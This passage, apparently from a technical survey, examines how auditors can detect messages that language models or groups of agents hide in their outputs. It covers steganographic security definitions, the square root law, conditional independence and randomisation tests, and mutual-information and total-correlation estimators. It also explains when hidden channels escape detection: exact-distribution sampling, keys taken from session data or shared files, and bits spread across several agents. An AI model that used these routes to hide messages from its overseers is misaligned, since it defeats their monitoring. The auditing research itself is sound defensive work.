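Hopper and colleagues turned this into a definition of security. Their warden knows the method, the cover distribution and the history of the conversation, but not the key, and chooses which messages Alice will hide. The warden then receives either texts with those messages hidden in them or ordinary texts, and has to say which. The warden's advantage is the difference in the probability of answering "hidden" between the two cases. A system is secure if this advantage is negligible for every warden with a feasible amount of computing time.

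They proved that such systems exist if and only if two conditions hold. First, there must be one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that these exist, though nobody has proved it. Second, the sender must be able to sample ordinary messages given the conversation so far, as a language model does whenever it runs, and those messages must vary enough to leave room for hidden content.

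Planting the secret does not help an auditor against such a system, because the definition already lets the warden choose the hidden messages. Access to the model's weights might help, because the definition assumes that the warden cannot get the key. An auditor might find the key stored in the weights or detect the model using it. The sender must also be able to carry out the cryptography, and the theorem does not show that a language model can do this unaided.

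### The square root law

Most of the older literature is about photographs, where the warden's advantage grows with the amount of data. Suppose the bank's assistant normally opens half its replies with "Hello" and half with "Hi", independently of earlier replies. A sender hides content in some of the greetings, and 70% of those replies open with "Hello".

If the sender uses 100 of 10,000 replies, the expected number of "Hello" openings rises by 20. That number normally varies by about 50 either way, so an auditor who accepts a 1% false alarm rate will catch the sender only about 3% of the time. If the sender uses 1% of a million replies, the excess is 2,000 but the normal variation is only about 500, so the auditor catches the sender about 95% of the time. To keep the chance of being caught at 3%, the sender can use only 1,000 of the million replies.

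The excess grows in proportion to the number of altered replies, but the normal variation grows with the square root of the total number of replies. A hundred times as many replies can therefore hide only ten times as much content, a result known as the square root law. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) proves it for covers made of independent random bits. Some detector becomes arbitrarily accurate if the payload grows faster than the square root of the cover's size, while every detector approaches random guessing if the payload grows more slowly. The proof for slower growth uses the same bound on error rates that Cachin used.

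Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity for Markov Covers*, extended the proof to covers in which each element depends on the one before. Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity*, tested three methods of hiding data in images against four detectors, and the results followed the law closely.

The proofs assume that the sender alters elements independently of one another and that the alterations change the distribution. Ker adds that the key has to grow at least in proportion to the payload. A shorter key leaves too few possible hiding places, so the warden can detect hidden messages better than the law suggests.

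The assumption that hiding a message changes the distribution is reasonable for photographs. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, explain that perfect security requires the sender to know the cover distribution, and that nobody has a perfect statistical model of digital media. Ryabko and Ryabko proved that for some complicated sources, any perfectly secure system that hides a fixed number of bits per symbol must itself be impossibly complex, and they thought natural language was probably one of these sources.

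Text from a language model is different because a program computes the probability of every possible next token. Anyone who can read those probabilities knows the cover distribution exactly and can hide a message without changing it. The square root law no longer applies, and the amount of hidden content can grow in proportion to the amount of text. If each reply can safely hide ten bits, a million replies can hide ten million bits. Sokota and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, as the source of ordinary text in their steganography experiments.

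In this kind of scheme, however, separate software uses the probabilities to choose the tokens. In an ordinary deployment, the model only computes probabilities, and code outside it samples from them at random. A model acting alone would have to shift its probabilities according to the secret and the key, so that the shifts cancelled out for anyone without the key. An auditor with the weights could look for such shifts by giving the model the same prompt with different secrets and comparing the probabilities.

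The law can also fail because the auditor knows too little. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) studies a sender who hides transmissions in the noise of a communication channel. If everyone knows the noise level exactly, the number of bits the sender can hide grows with the square root of the number of times the channel is used. It can grow in direct proportion to the number of uses if everyone knows only a range for the noise level.

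The same thing happens with the greetings. If the auditor knows only that the assistant normally says "Hello" between 49% and 51% of the time, a rise from 50% to 50.2% doesn't show that anything is hidden, however many replies the auditor checks. The sender can therefore keep hiding messages in 1% of the replies indefinitely. For this reason, Che and colleagues advise treating the law with some skepticism.

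### Testing for information beyond the overt content

Even when the replies depend on the secret, an auditor who alleges a hidden message still has to show that I(S;T|O) > 0, where O is the overt content.

A simple test for plain dependence works for any distribution. The auditor computes a measure of how well secrets and replies match, shuffles the secrets among the replies many times, and checks whether the real match is unusually good compared with the shuffled ones. If secrets and replies are independent, shuffling does not change the distribution of the data, so the false-alarm rate is correct whatever measure the auditor chose.

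Shah and Peters (2019) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that nothing comparable exists when the test must account for a continuous third variable. If a test of whether X and Y are independent given Z has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which they are conditionally independent, then its chance of detecting a conditional dependence is also at most 5% for every continuous distribution that has one. This holds at any sample size and however strong the dependence is.

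Suppose X is a four-digit PIN, Y is some measurement of the reply, and Z is a number with unlimited decimal places. Suppose also that X and Y depend on each other even when Z is known. If the PIN replaces the eleventh to fourteenth decimals of Z, then Z determines the PIN, Y adds no information about it, and X and Y become independent given Z. A test that ignores those decimals can't detect the change, and a test that examines them will miss a PIN placed in later decimals.

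Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020) similarly prove, in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, that any continuous distribution on a bounded range can be turned into a conditionally independent one by arbitrarily small movements of the data points.

Shah and Peters point out that their theorem requires Z to be continuous, and text is not. If Z takes only two values, the auditor can test for dependence separately within each. The same works if the overt content is one of 16 topics, since the auditor can shuffle the secrets among replies on the same topic. But if overt content means everything a reply openly states, no two of a thousand replies may share the same content, and the auditor then can't shuffle secrets between them. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of the hardness result that also covers discrete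 variables.

An auditor can avoid the theorem's limits by making assumptions. Kim and colleagues group similar values of Z and shuffle within each group, which is approximately valid if the distributions of X and Y each change little between nearby values of Z. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence: an adaptive binning perspective* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) shows that groups of two are enough to come within a constant factor of the best possible power when the distributions vary smoothly.

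When Z is a single number, a test that assumes smoothness needs only a modest amount of extra data. Neykov and colleagues found that for X and Y with a few possible values each, the smallest detectable dependence shrinks as n^(−2/5), so halving it takes nearly six times as much data. With text, the problem is that the smoothness assumption itself can fail. For example, an auditor who groups replies by topic might put all the replies about mortgages together. If real account numbers identify a branch and the replies mention regional house prices, the numbers and replies will be dependent within the group, even though the replies give the regional information openly.

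Shah and Peters propose using regression to predict X from Z and Y from Z, then checking whether the prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid only if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors, measured against the true conditional averages, shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of samples. With 10,000 samples, two equally accurate regressions would each need a mean squared error well below 0.01. Regression is more familiar than conditional independence testing, but an auditor still has to judge whether the regressions predict well enough from the content of a text.

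### Randomising the secret while holding the task fixed

Another solution, which suits an auditor much better, is to use a known distribution of X given Z. Shah and Peters note that this makes conditional independence testable. It works because, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, one can then draw new values of X as they would occur if conditional independence held. In most sciences this distribution has to come from a model of the data, but an auditor can create it by drawing the secret at random after fixing the task.

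Suppose the auditor writes 200 tasks, each specifying what the reply should openly state, such as a branch's opening hours and how to order a new card. For each task, the auditor picks one of four PINs at random, puts it in the prompt and records the reply. A decoder fixed in advance guesses the PIN from each reply and is right 80 times, compared with 50 expected by chance.

The auditor then draws 999 alternative sets of 200 PINs in the same way, leaving the tasks, replies and guesses unchanged, and counts the matches for each set. If the replies contain no information about the PINs, the real set is one more random draw, and its count is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000. If none of the alternatives reaches 80, the p-value is 1/1,000. The test needs no smoothness assumption and works even though every task is different.

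The auditor must settle the overt content before drawing the secret. If the auditor reads the content off the finished reply instead, the secret may have influenced it, and the auditor no longer knows the distribution of the secret given the content. In Holtzman's experiment, the secret word shaped the setting of the stories. Redrawing the words at random would show that the stories depended on them, but not whether the information lay in the setting or in something less visible.

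Specifying the content in the task avoids this problem, but the model may not follow the specification. If it mentions the weather for some PINs and not others, the test will count that as information beyond the specified content. The auditor then has to read the replies to see whether anything is hidden.

Randomisation makes the false-alarm rate correct, but the test can still miss a hidden message. A message encrypted with a one-time pad, using a fresh key for every reply, would pass because the replies are independent of the secrets for anyone without the keys. However, the sender needs a source of keys, and the auditor may control it.

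If the model derives its key from the customer's session number, a test on 200 prompts with different session numbers will show no link between the secrets and the replies. The auditor can instead run the same prompt several times, with the same session number, and change only the secret. The key then stays the same, so with a bare pad equal secrets give equal strings and different secrets give different ones, which the auditor can see without breaking the code. Repeating the prompt also exposes a key stored in the weights, unless the model combines it with random choices made earlier in the reply. An auditor who can make every run continue from the same opening words can hold those choices fixed too. But if the key reaches the model and its receiver by a route the auditor can't see or control, such as a file both can open, the replies may remain independent of the secrets however many times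 the auditor runs the test.

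## How estimators perform when the true answer is known

A randomisation test can show the bank's auditor that the replies depend on the secret, but not how much information they carry about it. A decoder gives a minimum, which may be far below the true figure. General-purpose estimators are designed to measure the whole amount from recorded pairs of secrets and replies. Researchers have tested them on artificial data with known mutual information and found that their estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

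### Counting and measuring distances

The plug-in estimator counts how often each combination of values occurs and puts the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information. The result is usually too high.

Suppose the auditor plants a yes-or-no secret, collects 5,000 replies and sorts them by wording into 1,000 equally common categories. Each category then holds about five replies. Even if the secret has no effect, five replies can't split evenly between "yes" and "no", so most categories appear to favour one answer. When two variables are independent and have a and b possible values, the plug-in estimate from N samples is on average about

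(a − 1)(b − 1) / 2N nats

Here the formula gives 999/10,000 nats, or 0.14 bits, when the true value is zero. The formula is an approximation, and with so few replies per category the exact figure is nearer 0.17 bits. A real dependence of 0.14 bits could let a decoder guess the secret correctly 72% of the time, so the false finding would look serious. Repeating the audit would not expose the error, because the estimate varies by less than 0.01 bits from one audit to the next. If no two replies were the same and the auditor treated each as its own category, the estimate would be the secret's full 1 bit, whatever the replies contained.

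For continuous measurements, a common choice is the KSG estimator, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published in 2004. For each sample, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other sample, where two samples count as near only if they are near in both X and Y. It then counts the samples within that distance in X alone, n_x, and in Y alone, n_y. The estimate is roughly the average of

log( kN / (n_x n_y) )

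If X and Y are independent, the share of samples that are near in both is about the product of the shares that are near in each, so the estimate is about zero. With 1,000 samples and k = 5, this happens when about 71 samples are near in X and 71 in Y. If only 10 are near in each, half of them are near in both, and the estimate is log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits.

KSG underestimates mutual information when the dependence is strong. With k = 1 and N samples, its estimate cannot exceed ln N + 0.58 nats, which is 10.8 bits for 1,000 samples. It also needs far more data as the number of dimensions grows. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that if the smallest features of a distribution are a tenth as wide as its range, an accurate estimate requires many more than 10 samples in one dimension and many more than 10¹⁰ in ten.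 They put the practical limit for methods of this kind at around ten dimensions.

### Training a network to score pairs

For data with hundreds of dimensions, researchers often train a neural network, called a critic, to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. The critic gives each pair a score T, and either of two formulas turns the scores into nats:

MINE: (average of T over real pairs) − ln(average of eᵀ over shuffled pairs)

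NWJ: (average of T over real pairs) − (average of eᵀ⁻¹ over shuffled pairs)

Belghazi and colleagues introduced MINE in 2018, and NWJ takes its name from a 2010 paper by Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. With unlimited data, neither formula can exceed the true mutual information, and both equal it when the critic is ideal. The ideal score for MINE is the logarithm of the ratio between the pair's probability as a real pair and its probability as a shuffled one. The ideal score for NWJ is that logarithm plus 1.

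Both formulas depend on shuffled pairs that almost never appear in limited data. Suppose the assistant holds one of 22,026 equally likely passwords and prints it in every reply, so the mutual information is ln 22,026, or 10 nats. The ratio is 22,026 when password and reply match and zero otherwise. Its average over all possible shuffled pairs is 1, but only one in 22,026 of those pairs matches.

A sample of 1,000 shuffled pairs has a 96% chance of containing no match. The sample average is then 0 instead of 1, and NWJ gives 11 nats. If one pair happens to match, the average is 22 and NWJ gives −11 nats. Over many repetitions the estimates average 10 nats, although no single estimate equals 10. MINE takes the logarithm of the same average, so its estimate is infinite when the critic is ideal and no pair matches.

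The variance bound that Song and Ermon proved for the average ratio also applies to NWJ. The average of the squared ratio over shuffled pairs equals the average of the ratio over real pairs, which is at least eᴵ. With an ideal critic and n shuffled pairs, the variance of the NWJ estimate is therefore at least (eᴵ − 1)/n. To get a standard error of 0.1 nats when the true mutual information is 10 nats, an auditor needs at least about 2.2 million shuffled pairs. Each additional bit of mutual information doubles that number.

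Training a real critic adds another error. If the shuffled sample contains nothing resembling the real pairs, training can raise the real pairs' scores without penalty. The estimate can then exceed the true value, even though textbooks call both formulas lower bounds. Song and Ermon proposed SMILE, a variant of MINE that caps the ratio before averaging it. In one test, SMILE had nearly a hundred times less variance than NWJ, with similar bias. But with the cap, the formula is no longer guaranteed to stay below the true value, even with unlimited data.

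InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, is much more stable. It sets the critic a multiple-choice question: which of the K replies in a batch belongs to this secret? If f is the critic's score, which must be positive, the estimate is the average of

log [ f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, yⱼ) ) ]

The sum includes f(xᵢ, yᵢ) itself, so the denominator is at least f(xᵢ, yᵢ)/K and the ratio is at most K. The estimate therefore cannot exceed log K, which is 6 bits for a batch of 64 and 7 bits for a batch of 128. If the model printed a 128-bit password in every reply, the InfoNCE estimate with a batch of 64 would still be at most 6 bits.

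A batch large enough to clear this ceiling still doesn't make InfoNCE accurate. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, proved that it targets a different divergence, which falls short of the mutual information for any finite batch. If the true value is I bits, InfoNCE gives on average at most

I − log₂( 1 + (2ᴵ − 1)/K )

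When the true value is 2 bits, the estimator yields at most 1.19 bits with a batch of 4, even though the ceiling of log₂ 4 would allow 2. With a batch of 64, it yields at most 1.93 bits. When the true value is 6 bits, a batch of 64 yields at most 5.0 bits.

InfoNCE-anchor, a correction to InfoNCE, adds a "none of these" option to the multiple-choice question. In ordinary InfoNCE, multiplying all the scores in one question by the same factor changes nothing, so the scores show only which pairs are more likely than others. The extra option sets the scale, so the scores estimate the probability ratio itself. The average of the ratio's logarithm over real pairs then estimates the mutual information, but it is no longer a lower bound.

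### Modelling the distributions

McAllester and Stratos estimate mutual information as a difference of entropies, H(X) − H(X|Y). They train one model to predict X on its own and another to predict X from Y, and use each model's average log loss as the estimate of the corresponding entropy. The difference is too low if the model that uses Y is weaker, and too high if the model of X alone is weaker.

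They compared this method with the critics on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, for which a formula gives the exact mutual information. Each method trained for 3,000 steps on fresh batches of 128 pairs. All figures are in nats.

| Method | True value 4.1 | True value 18.4 | True value 106.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 2.6 | 9.4 | 34.6 |
| NWJ | 2.0 | 9.3 | 50.5 |
| InfoNCE | 2.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
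| Difference of entropies | 4.2 | 18.4 | 104.2 |

The difference of entropies was nearly as accurate when McAllester and Stratos replaced its Gaussian models with logistic ones, which have the wrong shape. But Gaussian variables are unusually easy to model, and the comparison overstates every method's accuracy because the researchers chose the settings that brought each one closest to the known answer, which an auditor would not have. McAllester and Stratos also report that MINE and NWJ were highly unstable at large values and often produced completely wrong figures.

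With a planted secret, the method becomes the Barber–Agakov bound and, apart from sampling error, can only give too low a figure.

*MINDE* (2023) introduced an estimator based on diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from data. MINDE adds noise to X in gradually increasing amounts and trains a network to remove it, sometimes with Y as a hint and sometimes without. If Y contains information about X, the hint changes the best way to remove the noise. With s for the network's output, which points from noisy data towards likelier values, and g for the rate at which noise is added, the estimate is

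I(X;Y) ≈ ½ ∫ g(t)² E‖ s(xₜ, t | y) − s(xₜ, t) ‖² dt

The integral runs over the noise levels t. Squares are never negative, so any discrepancy between the network's two outputs raises the estimate even when X and Y are independent. Foresti and colleagues found that methods of this kind need the most data and tend to overestimate when they have too little.

They also identified an error in the other direction, which makes estimates too low. The calculation has to start with a little noise already in the data, and for sharply concentrated distributions even a trace of noise destroys much of the information. In a test with 64 dimensions and a true value of 128 nats, MINDE estimated about 100 nats for Gaussian data. It estimated only 50 for the same data after a reversible recoding that made each number uniformly distributed but left the true value unchanged.

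### Three checks that need no known answer

Nobody knows the true mutual information for real photographs, but it must still obey certain rules. Song and Ermon turned some of these rules into tests on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). In each test, X was one or two whole images and Y was the top rows of the same images.

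In the independence test, Y contained no rows, so the estimate should have been zero. In the data-processing test, the researchers added a second copy of the image, with fewer rows showing in Y. The copy contains nothing new, so the estimate should have stayed the same. In the additivity test, they used two unrelated images, each with its own top rows, and the estimate should have doubled.

| Method | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
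|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| MINE | Passed | Failed on MNIST | Failed |
| SMILE | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Separate models of X, Y and the pair | Failed | Failed on CIFAR-10 | Passed |

The critics failed the additivity test whenever Y contained more than a few rows, giving about the same estimate for two images as for one. In the bank example, an auditor who pooled the replies to two customers with unrelated account numbers might report the same total leak as for one customer. The method with separate models, which is related to the difference of entropies, almost exactly doubled its estimate for two images but gave nonzero estimates where there was no information.

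Song and Ermon conclude that the critics do badly when mutual information is high and the separate models do badly when it is low. An auditor can run the same tests on replies and activations. An estimator that fails any of them is unreliable for that data, but passing them all doesn't prove its estimates right, since a method that always returned half the true value would also pass.

### Benchmarks with images and text

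To get realistic data with a known answer, researchers often pair items that share only a class. If two MNIST images show the same randomly chosen digit but are otherwise unrelated, their mutual information is the entropy of the digit, ln 10 or about 2.3 nats, as long as every digit is legible. Lee and Rhee (2024) applied this method to images and text in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*. They set the mutual information to intermediate values with a binary symmetric channel, which flips a yes-or-no label at a known rate.

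Ryu and colleagues used this suite to test InfoNCE-anchor on Gaussian data, MNIST images and embeddings of film reviews. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a passage. With true values from 2 to 10 bits and a batch size of 64, InfoNCE-anchor gave the most accurate estimates across the three kinds of data.

The broadest recent comparison is the July 2026 test suite by Foresti and colleagues. One half starts from simple distributions with known mutual information, from 0 to 10 nats, and distorts them with reversible transformations. The other half links real images through a class or a continuous quantity such as brightness. The table gives the size of the error in nats at the highest true value in each image test. The CIFAR-10 tests used embeddings from an image-recognition network instead of raw pixels.

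| Method | MNIST pixels, shared digit (true value 2.3) | MNIST pixels, linked brightness (true value 5) | CIFAR-10, 16 dimensions (true value 2.3) | CIFAR-10, 512 dimensions (true value 2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | Too slow | Too slow | 0.00 | Too slow |
| MINE | 0.40 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| NWJ | 1.36 | 3.49 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | Too slow | Too slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.12 | Unstable |

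These results explain why Foresti and colleagues found that no estimator was best in every setting. KSG, which is the oldest of these methods and needs the least computation, was the most accurate on compact embeddings but unusable on raw pixels. MINDE had the smallest error on the brightness test, but a second version was off by about 4 nats on the 16-dimensional embeddings even when the true value was zero. The critics failed completely on raw CIFAR-10 pixels but were almost perfect on embeddings of the same images. Foresti and colleagues therefore recommend compressing the data first, even for neural methods.

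Every method underestimated mutual information when the true value was high, including on simple Gaussian data, partly because computer arithmetic has limited precision. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 have a mutual information of 6.6 nats. To report a higher figure, a method has to distinguish that correlation from one even closer to 1, and standard 32-bit arithmetic is barely precise enough to do this.

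Foresti and colleagues also tested a channel that usually transmits the same symbol and only occasionally an informative one. Most estimators failed to learn the rare part and gave poor results. An assistant that prints the password in a few replies out of a hundred would pose the same problem.

The closest test to an audit of text is in *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, by Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025). They took 4,000 pairs of film reviews, computed embeddings with a Llama-3 language model and compressed each embedding to 16 numbers. They calculated the true mutual information numerically as about 2.1.

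Their own estimator gave 2.01, MINE 1.83 and InfoNCE 1.64. The lowest estimate, 0.91, came from a method that transforms each variable separately and then assumes their dependence is Gaussian. Eight runs of that method had a standard deviation of only 0.05, so repeating the experiment would not have revealed the problem. The ranking also changed with the data. On embeddings from BERT, an older language model, MINE and InfoNCE both came within 0.1 of the true value of 1.5, while the estimator that had been most accurate on the Llama-3 embeddings gave 1.22.

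All of these benchmarks measure plain mutual information. Claims about hidden messages depend on I(S;T|O), the information that remains after accounting for the overt content, which auditors often compute as the difference between two estimates. *When Does Text Inform?* (Andrews and Mengaldo, 2026) tested six measures on a problem of that form, asking how much a written annotation helps predict a signal beyond what the signal's own past reveals.

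One experiment used a generated wave with flat stretches and correct, incorrect and irrelevant annotations at 1,279 points. All six measures ranked the correct annotations highest. But KSG gave nearly the same score to incorrect and irrelevant annotations, although most of the incorrect ones stated the opposite of the truth and so carried information. MINE and InfoNCE distinguished the incorrect annotations from the irrelevant ones.

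On seven real datasets, where the text added little, KSG and MINE sometimes gave negative values, which are impossible for conditional mutual information, and InfoNCE gave inflated ones. The two estimates have different biases, which don't cancel when the auditor subtracts one from the other. If the true value is small, the leftover bias can be larger than it. Andrews and Mengaldo advise comparing an estimate with what the same method gives for shuffled or misaligned text. Much of the bias is common to both results, so this comparison removes bias that a comparison with zero would leave in.

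### When a few hundred samples are enough

Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that neural estimators can work with little data, even when the data are complex, if the dependence is simple. For each sample, they generated ten pairs of correlated numbers with a total mutual information of 4 bits. They then passed the ten numbers on each side through a fixed random neural network that turned them into 500. With 256 samples, fewer than the 500 dimensions on each side, their procedure recovered almost exactly 4 bits.

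The auditor first sets some data aside and trains a critic on the rest. The estimate on the training data keeps rising as the critic fits accidental patterns, while the estimate on the held-out data rises and then collapses. The auditor takes the training estimate from the moment when the held-out estimate peaks. They repeat this with critics that summarise each variable in more and more numbers, until the resulting estimate stops rising.

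The auditor then splits the data into two parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and computes the estimate on each part to expose any bias that depends on sample size. For example, with the bank's 1,000 categories and a yes-or-no secret, the plug-in estimator would give about 0.014 bits for 50,000 replies unrelated to the secret, 0.029 for halves of the data and 0.043 for thirds. These estimates rise in a straight line with the number of parts. Extending the line back to zero parts, which corresponds to unlimited data, gives the correct answer of zero. If the line is clearly curved, Abdelaleem and colleagues tell the user to report that the estimation failed.

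The result with 256 samples required a critic that summarised each variable in at least ten numbers, the true dimension of the dependence. It also required that dimension to be small. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 pairs of numbers instead of ten, the estimator recovered only part of the information, even with 100,000 samples. With 500 pairs, each contributing 0.008 bits, the estimate stayed far too low whatever the size of the critic.

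Accuracy also depended on the amount of information. When the true value was 8 bits, InfoNCE levelled off near 7 bits, the limit for its batch size of 128, and SMILE greatly overestimated the value when it had plenty of data. A version of SMILE that penalises overly detailed summaries remained accurate.

Estimating mutual information between images took more data. In a version of MNIST, one image in each pair was a rotated digit and the other was a different example of the same digit covered in noise, so the true value was about 3.3 bits. From 16,384 pairs, the procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. With fewer than about 4,000 pairs, the estimates were too low. Abdelaleem and colleagues suggest that separate clusters of digits are harder to learn than a smooth relationship. About 500 pairs were still enough to show that the mutual information was above zero.

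With noisy CIFAR-10 photographs, estimates from a network trained from scratch were still rising at around 100,000 pairs. The estimates stabilised quickly when the researchers started from a network already trained on far more data.

A stable estimate near zero does not rule out a leak. In these experiments, every critic's estimates stayed near zero until the sample reached a certain size. If an auditor's full sample is smaller than that, the estimates from the full sample, its halves and its thirds will all be near zero, just as they would be if there were no leak. A well-encrypted message would give the same result at any feasible sample size.

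### How far the test data resemble text and activations

Language model activations have many dimensions. For example, each layer of Qwen3-8B, the model from the PIN experiment, represents each token with 4,096 numbers. The PIN's first digit may still be an easy case for these estimators, because it has only ten possible values and a linear probe could nearly always read it. In that respect it resembles the CIFAR-10 embeddings, where almost every method succeeded. A secret weakly encoded across hundreds of directions would be more like the experiments with 100 or 500 weakly correlated pairs, where the estimates were far too low.

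The image and embedding benchmarks stop at about 10 bits, so they don't show whether estimators can measure a secret as large as a 128-bit password in activations. Estimators have come close to values of that size only on artificial distributions such as Gaussians.

For text, the resemblance is weaker. All the text benchmarks with a known non-zero answer use embeddings, and the pairs in Lee and Rhee's suite share a class. For film reviews, the class is whether the reviewer liked the film, which a language model's embedding is likely to preserve. The embedding may not preserve whether a reply opens with "Hello" or "Hi", or what the first letters of its sentences spell. Compressing the embedding to 16 numbers could remove still more. By the data-processing inequality, no estimator can recover what those steps discard. Chen and colleagues found that compression lost almost nothing from their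 reviews, but that result doesn't apply to a message whose sender chose features that an embedding doesn't preserve.

McAllester and Stratos modelled words directly instead of using embeddings in their tests on news articles and on English sentences paired with their German translations. Their estimate of the mutual information was 54.7 bits for the translations and −2.6 for shuffled pairs, whose true value is zero. The shuffled result suggests that the method doesn't produce large estimates when there is no shared information, but nobody knows how close 54.7 is to the true value.

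An auditor can build a closer benchmark from the bank's own replies by using Lee and Rhee's binary channel. For each reply, the auditor draws a random bit, flips it with 10% probability, and changes the greeting to "Hello" or "Hi" according to the result. The greeting then carries 0.53 bits of information about the original bit. If an estimator returns about 0.53 for the edited replies and about zero after the auditor shuffles the bits, it can measure that kind of signal in those replies, though it might still miss a message hidden in another feature.

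## Total correlation and dependence spread over many variables

Most estimators compare two variables at a time, such as a secret and a reply. Pairwise comparisons can't detect a secret encrypted with a one-time pad, but total correlation measures the dependence among the secret, the key and the message together. An auditor might therefore hope to use it to find hidden messages, especially in a group of agents (language models that take actions as well as write text).

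### One hidden bit and nine public ones

Total correlation is, as *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the amount saved by encoding several variables together instead of separately. For the secret S, the key K and the message T of a one-bit pad, the saving is the same as for two coins and a record of whether they match:

TC(S,K,T) = 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit

Suppose the bank runs ten agents, and each starts its daily report by stating whether the stock market rose or fell the day before. If a rise and a fall are equally likely, the ten statements take 10 bits to encode separately and 1 bit together, so their total correlation is 9 bits.

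The total correlation is nine times as high as for the pad, even though nobody has hidden anything. Without a record of the keys, total correlation also cannot detect the pad, because TC(S,T) = 0. Neither a high value nor a value of zero therefore shows whether something is concealed.

The auditor can remove the market's effect by comparing only days on which the market moved the same way. The total correlation of the ten statements then falls to zero. But this works only if the auditor knows about all the public information the agents respond to.

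A group can also spread a single hidden bit over all its members. Suppose nine agents each toss a coin and the tenth reports whether the number of heads is odd or even. The total correlation is 10 − 9 = 1 bit. Any nine of the ten outputs are independent, so an auditor who cannot observe one of the agents will find no dependence.

### Synergy, redundancy and the balance between them

The pad and the market reports differ in how the variables share information. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide the information that two sources X₁ and X₂ carry about a target Y into four parts:

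I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

Redundancy is information that either source provides on its own, and synergy is information available only from both together. Two agents' statements about the market are redundant. The key and the message have 1 bit of synergy about the secret because neither reveals anything about it alone.

The data supply only three numbers: the mutual information of Y with X₁, with X₂ and with the pair. The four parts are therefore undetermined until someone chooses a definition of redundancy, and some of the properties that researchers want from a definition are incompatible with each other. One common choice defines redundancy as the smaller of Y's mutual information with X₁ and its mutual information with X₂.

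This choice can create synergy between unconnected agents. Suppose two such agents each choose between two moves and repeat their own last move 90% of the time. Each agent's current move carries 0.53 bits about its own next move, so the pair carries 1.06 bits about the pair of next moves. The definition counts 0.53 bits as redundancy and the other 0.53 as synergy.

With more sources, the number of parts grows so quickly that Riedl and Rosas call the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables. A simpler approach uses a second measure of overall dependence, the dual total correlation:

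DTC(X₁,…,Xₙ) = H(X₁,…,Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all the others)

This is the joint entropy minus the uncertainty that remains about each variable once all the others are known. The O-information is the total correlation minus the dual total correlation. A positive value means that redundancy outweighs synergy, and a negative value means the opposite. Here are the values in bits for the bank's examples:

| Variables | Total correlation | Dual total correlation | O-information |
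|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, key and message | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Secret and message, without the key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine coin tosses and their parity | 1 | 9 | −8 |
| Ten copies of a public bit | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| The pad and the ten copies together | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The O-information distinguishes the pad from the copying, which total correlation alone does not. But it gives only the net balance, so the ten copies outweigh the pad when the auditor measures all thirteen variables together.

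A negative value is not evidence of concealment either. The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit, which a public formula computes from the other digits to catch typing errors. If the other digits are random, the card number has the same structure as the coin tosses and their parity, so it also gives a negative value.

### Why synergy is common but hard to capture

Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Dark Matter*, proved that synergy dominates most large systems whose joint distributions are drawn at random. For binary variables, with every distribution equally likely, their formula gives an average O-information of about −1.6 bits for ten variables, and each further variable lowers it by about 0.28 bits. They needed more than 1,000 draws of random eight-variable Gaussian systems to find one in which redundancy dominated.

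Liardi and colleagues say that nobody knows whether synergy also dominates real systems, which are not random draws. Ten agents that act independently have an O-information of zero, but the dependence among ten copies of one model given the same prompt may well be mostly redundant.

The same work shows that common statistical models fail to capture synergy. The researchers generated data with interactions among three or more variables, then fitted models that allow only pairwise interactions. These models matched the original averages and covariances to within about 1%. However, their O-information was too high, and the sum of their total correlation and dual total correlation was too low, which together suggest that the models missed some of the synergy. The gap widened as the number of variables grew.

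In the extreme case of the pad, all the covariances between the secret, key and message are zero, so a Gaussian model fitted to them gives a total correlation of zero instead of 1 bit. Models in which each variable depends directly on at most one other also miss this dependence, because their O-information cannot be negative. These models remain popular partly because a fast algorithm can find the best one, whereas finding the best general network is NP-hard.

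### Estimating total correlation in steps

An auditor can avoid choosing such a model by turning total correlation into a sum of mutual informations:

TC(X₁,…,Xₙ) = I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁,X₂;X₃) + … + I(X₁,…,Xₙ₋₁;Xₙ)

In the one-time pad, the secret and the key share no information, but together they share 1 bit with the message, so the total correlation is 0 + 1 = 1 bit. For the ten copies, it is the sum of nine terms of 1 bit each, or 9 bits.

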